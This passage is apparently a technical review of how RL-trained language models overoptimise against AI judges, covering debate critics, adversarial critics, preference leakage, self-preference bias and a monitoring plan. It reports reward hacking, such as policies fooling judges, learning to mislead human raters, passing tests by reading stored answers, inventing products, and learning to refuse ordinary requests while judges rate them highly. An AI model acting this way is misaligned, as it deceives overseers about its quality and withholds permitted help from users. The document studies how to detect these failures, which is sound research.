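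An untrained critic also helps only some judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model wrote and criticised solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged them. In three of five pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often the judge rejected correct ones. The critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers in those three pairings. In the other two, the critic had no effect and was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judge in those pairings also did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself.

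Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition is plausible. It would favour debate training, in which the policy and the critic are the same model, so when the policy becomes more capable than the frozen judge, the critic does too.

### Checking one criticism at a time

A critic gains less from making false claims if something other than the judge checks them. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their training around such a check. The critic names one probable flaw in an answer, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program, and an outside validator tests only that claim. If the flaw is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

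One check can stand in for many because a single failure is enough to make an answer wrong. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ passes check $c$, and 0 if it fails. The answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, which means that the lowest value of $R$ is 1. Finding the lowest value directly could take endless checks, so the critic searches for it:

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

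This is the debate objective, except that a test result replaces the judge's verdict, so the critic gets no reward for an eloquent critique of a correct fact.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator checked disputed facts against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

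Wu and colleagues also tried freezing the critic and, separately, replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, the smaller model.

| Version | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
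| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, the policy achieved the highest share of correct facts, but partly because it wrote fewer facts altogether. With the trained critic, it wrote more correct facts than before and fewer incorrect ones. The policy also soon learned to evade the frozen critic. About 81% of the frozen critic's objections were wrong, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's late in training.

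Programming showed the same pattern. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The effect on the final programs was small. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, the policy solved 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

Random verdicts from the validator left the policy slightly worse than it started, so the benefit depends on the validator. Wikipedia and a running program supply information that persuasive wording from the critic or the policy cannot change. The method works where a claim can be checked, as does requiring a judge to commit to its own answer first. If the validator were a language model with a consistent bias, the critic would be rewarded for objections that appeal to that bias, and more rounds of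 training would reinforce those objections.

### Critics for writing and research

Nothing comparable can settle whether an essay is well organised. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a critic to give useful advice. The critic comments on a draft and the policy revises it. GPT-OSS-120B scores the whole exchange from 1 to 10, based on whether the advice identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, and whether that part of the draft improved. DPO trains the policy to prefer the revision to the draft.

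Both models started from Qwen3-8B. The table gives the policy's scores out of 100 on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks.

| Source of the advice | Score after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained as a critic | 75.4 |
| 8B critic, trained once | 76.0 |
| 8B critic, retrained in each of three rounds | 76.7 |

Before the policy had any further training, revising a draft with the trained critic's advice added 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for revising without advice and 0.6 for revising with advice meant for a different draft. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people chose the policy with the retrained critic 36 times and chose 5 times the policy whose critic was trained only once, with 8 ties and one undecided case. Retraining the critic may not explain all of that lead, because the policy with the retrained critic also learned from new drafts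 in each round, while the other used a single batch.

However, this critic does not protect the judge. It is rewarded when GPT-OSS-120B approves of the revision, and the policy learns from the same revisions, so neither is trained to reveal the judge's mistakes. In debate, by contrast, the critic is rewarded for exposing what the judge would otherwise overrate. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample of the exchanges, and it picked the same best advice as GPT-OSS-120B for 89.5% of prompts. That agreement rules out many quirks of one judge but not weaknesses that the two share, and three rounds may be too few for the policy to find those weaknesses.

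It is uncertain whether an adversarial critic would do better on such tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, one arguing for a true claim and the other for a false one. Human judges, about half of whom began with a mistaken view of the topic, improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Results were mixed for AI judges without planted beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

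No model trained on these verdicts, so the debaters had not learned any judge's weaknesses. A persuasive opponent could still mislead some AI judges, which is a warning for debate training because it rewards the critic for attacking correct answers as well as wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to extend their work to tasks without known answers and suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as the standard. But GPT-OSS-120B served as such a judge for the policies that learned to refuse ordinary requests, and it gave their refusals top marks.

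## How can the failure be noticed without known answers?

Most of the experiments so far detected overoptimisation by comparing the judge's verdicts with a better standard, such as known maths answers or a larger model kept out of training. A developer training a model to write essays or research plans usually has no such standard, and one who had a better judge would probably train on it. The developer therefore can't simply stop training when the model's true quality peaks.

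The usual training charts don't help detect this failure. A policy that exploits its reward model can show a rising reward and a KL divergence within its limit, just as a healthy run does (Bajaj, 2026, *Evaluation Blindness*).

### Why the training judge overstates progress

Testing on new prompts is not enough to reveal the failure if the same judge marks the answers. In one of Wang's pairings, a frozen judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of a small policy's answers to held-out maths problems before training and 91% after 150 steps. Over the same period, the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

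A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose training raises true quality by 0.5 points, but also inflates the training judge's scores by 2.5 points and the second judge's by 1.5. The training judge's scores then rise by 3 points and the second judge's by 2, which is smaller but still four times the true improvement.

Judges related to the policy are especially likely to overrate it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write 30,000 answers. They trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model to imitate each set, then had the three larger models judge the copies. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own "student", the copy trained on its answers, exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student 62% and the other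 gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%, because 62 is 24% higher than 50. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge is related to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, which wrote answers to imitate | 23.6% |
| The source was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
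| Same family, older series | 2.8% |
| Same model, which supplied preference labels for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to training on a judge's verdicts. Its score is much lower, but that score comes from a single batch of labels, so it doesn't show how much the bias would grow over many rounds. The effect also depended on the pair of judges. The score between GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1%, perhaps because those two have similar preferences.

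A judge can also favour its own family of models without any training link. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. They compared how different judges treated the same family, because some families write better answers and a judge's preference for its own family over others could reflect quality rather than bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. Yi wrote the weakest answers, but the Yi judge still gave them 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the other judges.

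Being from the same model family as the judge raised a model's score by an average of 6.7 percentage points, and accounting for human verdicts did not reduce the effect. By comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard was about 1.1 points.

Hiding the models' names from a judge does little to stop it favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias.

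Many judges favour outputs from their own model family, but some don't. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges were biased towards their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was biased against its own by 2.8 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable family preference for any of three models' answers. A developer therefore has to measure the bias for each judge and task.

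### How much of the gain comes from the judge's labels?

Even a real improvement may have little to do with the judge's feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many developers first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. The second stage might help only because the answers used in the first stage came from a weaker model.

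To test this, the study trained several open models on the same prompts in different ways. Models that imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest usually had a win rate more than 10 points higher than models that imitated GPT-3.5 on all of them. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did as well or better. When the first stage also used GPT-4's answers, adding GPT-4's preference labels helped little or not at all. The results were similar when Claude was both the source of answers and the judge.

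Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which models choose among 100 answers. The stronger model's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Preference labels improved the policy, but imitating the stronger model worked better because the policy's own samples contained too few excellent answers to reinforce.

The evaluation used the same judge and prompt as the training labels, which should have favoured the policies trained on those labels. But it may also have favoured imitation, because GPT-4 was grading models trained to copy its answers. Li and colleagues found that imitation produced far more leakage than DPO. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that earlier studies used a weak baseline than that imitation is better. A developer can run the same control by training a copy of the starting model to imitate the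 judge's own answers, then asking people to compare it with the policy.

### Tasks with checkable answers

A developer can mix in some tasks that software can check. For example, a model that writes business reports could sometimes work from a table of figures, and software could compare the figures in the report with the table. The check must not be part of the reward, just as the exact-match check in Zhou's experiments was hidden.

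Developers can include trap prompts, for which a high score is a sign of a fault. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes AI systems that review contracts and code. One of the 47 contract tests mistakenly required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The system passed even that test, which revealed that it had been reading stored answers. Without access to them, it passed 68.1% of the tests. For report writing, a trap could ask for a figure that the source documents don't contain. If the judge gives high marks to reports that invent one, the developer has found a weakness that the policy could learn to exploit.

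Testing a model on tasks with checkable answers may miss exploits that work only on matters of taste. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and more on writing. A model might keep its figures accurate while adding flattery that the judge overrates.

### Human ratings and unrelated judges

Periodic human ratings cover the whole task, but small samples reveal only large changes. If people compare 200 new answers with the starting model's, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Raters also disagree, and the two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues kept gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators, so raters need enough time to check claims as well as read them.

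An unrelated judge can compare far more answers. It should come from a different developer and, as far as the developer can tell, have learned from different models' outputs. It should also see each pair in both orders. If a judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, its two verdicts conflict with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac12$$

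Random error alone can't make a judge contradict itself more than half the time when the order of the two answers is swapped. The Gemma judge tested by Awuni and colleagues reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have been choosing by position.

A fall in an unrelated judge's scores is a useful warning, but a rise is only weak evidence that training is going well. Liu and colleagues' policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests still scored about as well as leading models on Arena-Hard, under a judge they had not used in training.

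### Length and variety

A length-controlled comparison estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This helps detect padding. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference grew with answer length on two benchmarks, so the comparison may also reduce that bias. But it misses exploits that leave length unchanged. In one of Wang's pairings, answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, and the others averaged 183.

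To detect a loss of variety, the developer has to sample several answers to the same prompt. Bajaj cites Pandey's study of AI systems in use, in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the variety of outputs fell 6.5-fold.

A policy can appear to be learning when its answers are only becoming less varied. After 50 steps, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers had risen by 13 and 23 points in two of Wang's pairings. When the policies always chose the most probable next word, accuracy had changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, both within the margin of error. The policies had mostly learned to give their usual answer more consistently. Developers should therefore measure accuracy both ways.

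### Reading the answers

Reading high-scoring answers can reveal an exploit that nobody thought to measure. If an exploit appears in 10% of them, a random sample of 30 will include at least one example 96% of the time. If it appears in 1%, the chance is only 26%, so the developer needs some way other than random sampling to choose which answers to read.

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) suggests tracking each prompt separately. Abahana trained models about the size of GPT-2 and had Claude and an OpenAI model score their answers at successive checkpoints. In 3 of 12 settings, the reward rose while Claude's score fell on individual prompts, but the averages never showed this. On one prompt about tax software, the reward rose as the trained model went from recommending real products to inventing "UberTax" and "LyftTax". Claude's score fell from 6 to 2 and the OpenAI model's from 7 to 4.

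But many of the flagged changes may be noise. Of 1,920 changes on individual prompts, the reward rose and the Claude score fell in 127, the opposite happened in 122, both rose in 100, and both fell in 99. Two unrelated scores would produce similar counts. The flags are more useful for choosing answers to read than for estimating how often the policy exploits the reward.

Readers also need to check the details. In one answer that fooled Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Someone reading for style would probably miss the error.

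### Tuning the judge on a few expert labels

Developers who adjust a judge until it matches a small set of expert labels may overfit it to those labels. Wahi tuned a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The tuned judge gave exactly the expert score for 80% of the tuning set, but matched only 51.9% of the reference scores for all 54 code directories. The paper gives the size of the tuning set as 15 directories in one place and 10 in another, so the judge matched only about 41% or 45% of the scores outside that set. With its original instructions, the judge had matched 46.3% of all 54.

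Experts scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. Overfitting is one possible explanation, but the tuned judge's scores may have differed from that model's partly because the model's scores differed from the experts'.

Rewriting the scoring criteria over six versions of the instructions brought no lasting gain on the full set. The one clear improvement, from 42.6% to 51.9%, came from making the judge explain its reasons before scoring. A developer should tune the judge on one set of expert labels and test it on another. Neither set should be the only check on the policy, because the developer has already used both to choose the judge.

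### A monitoring plan for one training run

Suppose a developer trains a policy for 1,000 steps to write one-page reports from supplied documents. One frozen judge scores each report from 0 to 10. Before training, the developer sets aside 300 prompts, including a few traps and 100 prompts with figures that software can check.

Every 100 steps, the training judge scores reports on both training prompts and held-out prompts, and software checks the figures. An unrelated judge compares the new reports with the starting model's, in both orders and correcting for length. The policy also writes 16 reports for each of 50 prompts so the developer can measure variety. Every 200 steps, people compare 200 pairs of reports without knowing which model wrote which. The developer then reads 30 high-scoring reports, starting with those the judges or raters disagree about.

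The table shows invented readings for three runs, each with a different failure.

| Measurement | At the start | Overfitting | Judge exploitation | Diversity collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge, training prompts | 6.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Training judge, held-out prompts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Reports with correct figures | 80% | 79% | 68% | 82% |
| Unrelated judge prefers the new report | – | 51% | 58% | 61% |
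| People prefer the new report | – | 49% | 38% | 60% |
| Different reports among 16 (Vendi score) | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The gap between the first two rows shows overfitting. The same judge marks the responses to both sets of prompts, so its biases can't explain why the policy does so much better on the prompts it trained on. More prompts and fresher labels should reduce the overfitting. If the developer trains with DPO on stored pairs, the equivalent test is whether the policy ranks its training pairs much more accurately than new pairs labelled by the same judge.

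With judge exploitation, the first two rows agree because the trick works on any prompt. The human raters and the checked figures reveal the problem, but the unrelated judge misses it here because it shares the training judge's weakness. New labels from the training judge would reward the same trick, so the developer should return to a checkpoint from before the decline and correct the judge with outside information.

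Diversity collapse appears only in the last row, while every measure of individual reports improves. The developer should then measure variety again among only the reports that people rate highly, to find out whether the loss of variety is harmful.

Repeated checks will produce some false alarms. If the policy is exactly as good as the starting model, the chance that its win rate falls at least two standard errors below 50% in one or more of five rounds of human comparisons is about 11%. At three standard errors, the chance is under 1%. A win rate of 38% is 3.4 standard errors below 50%, which justifies stopping the run. For a smaller drop, the developer can pause the run and collect another 200 comparisons.

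Choosing the checkpoint with the best readings also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The developer should therefore keep some prompts unused until the end, then have people compare the chosen checkpoint's answers to them with those of both the starting model and the copy trained to imitate the judge's answers.
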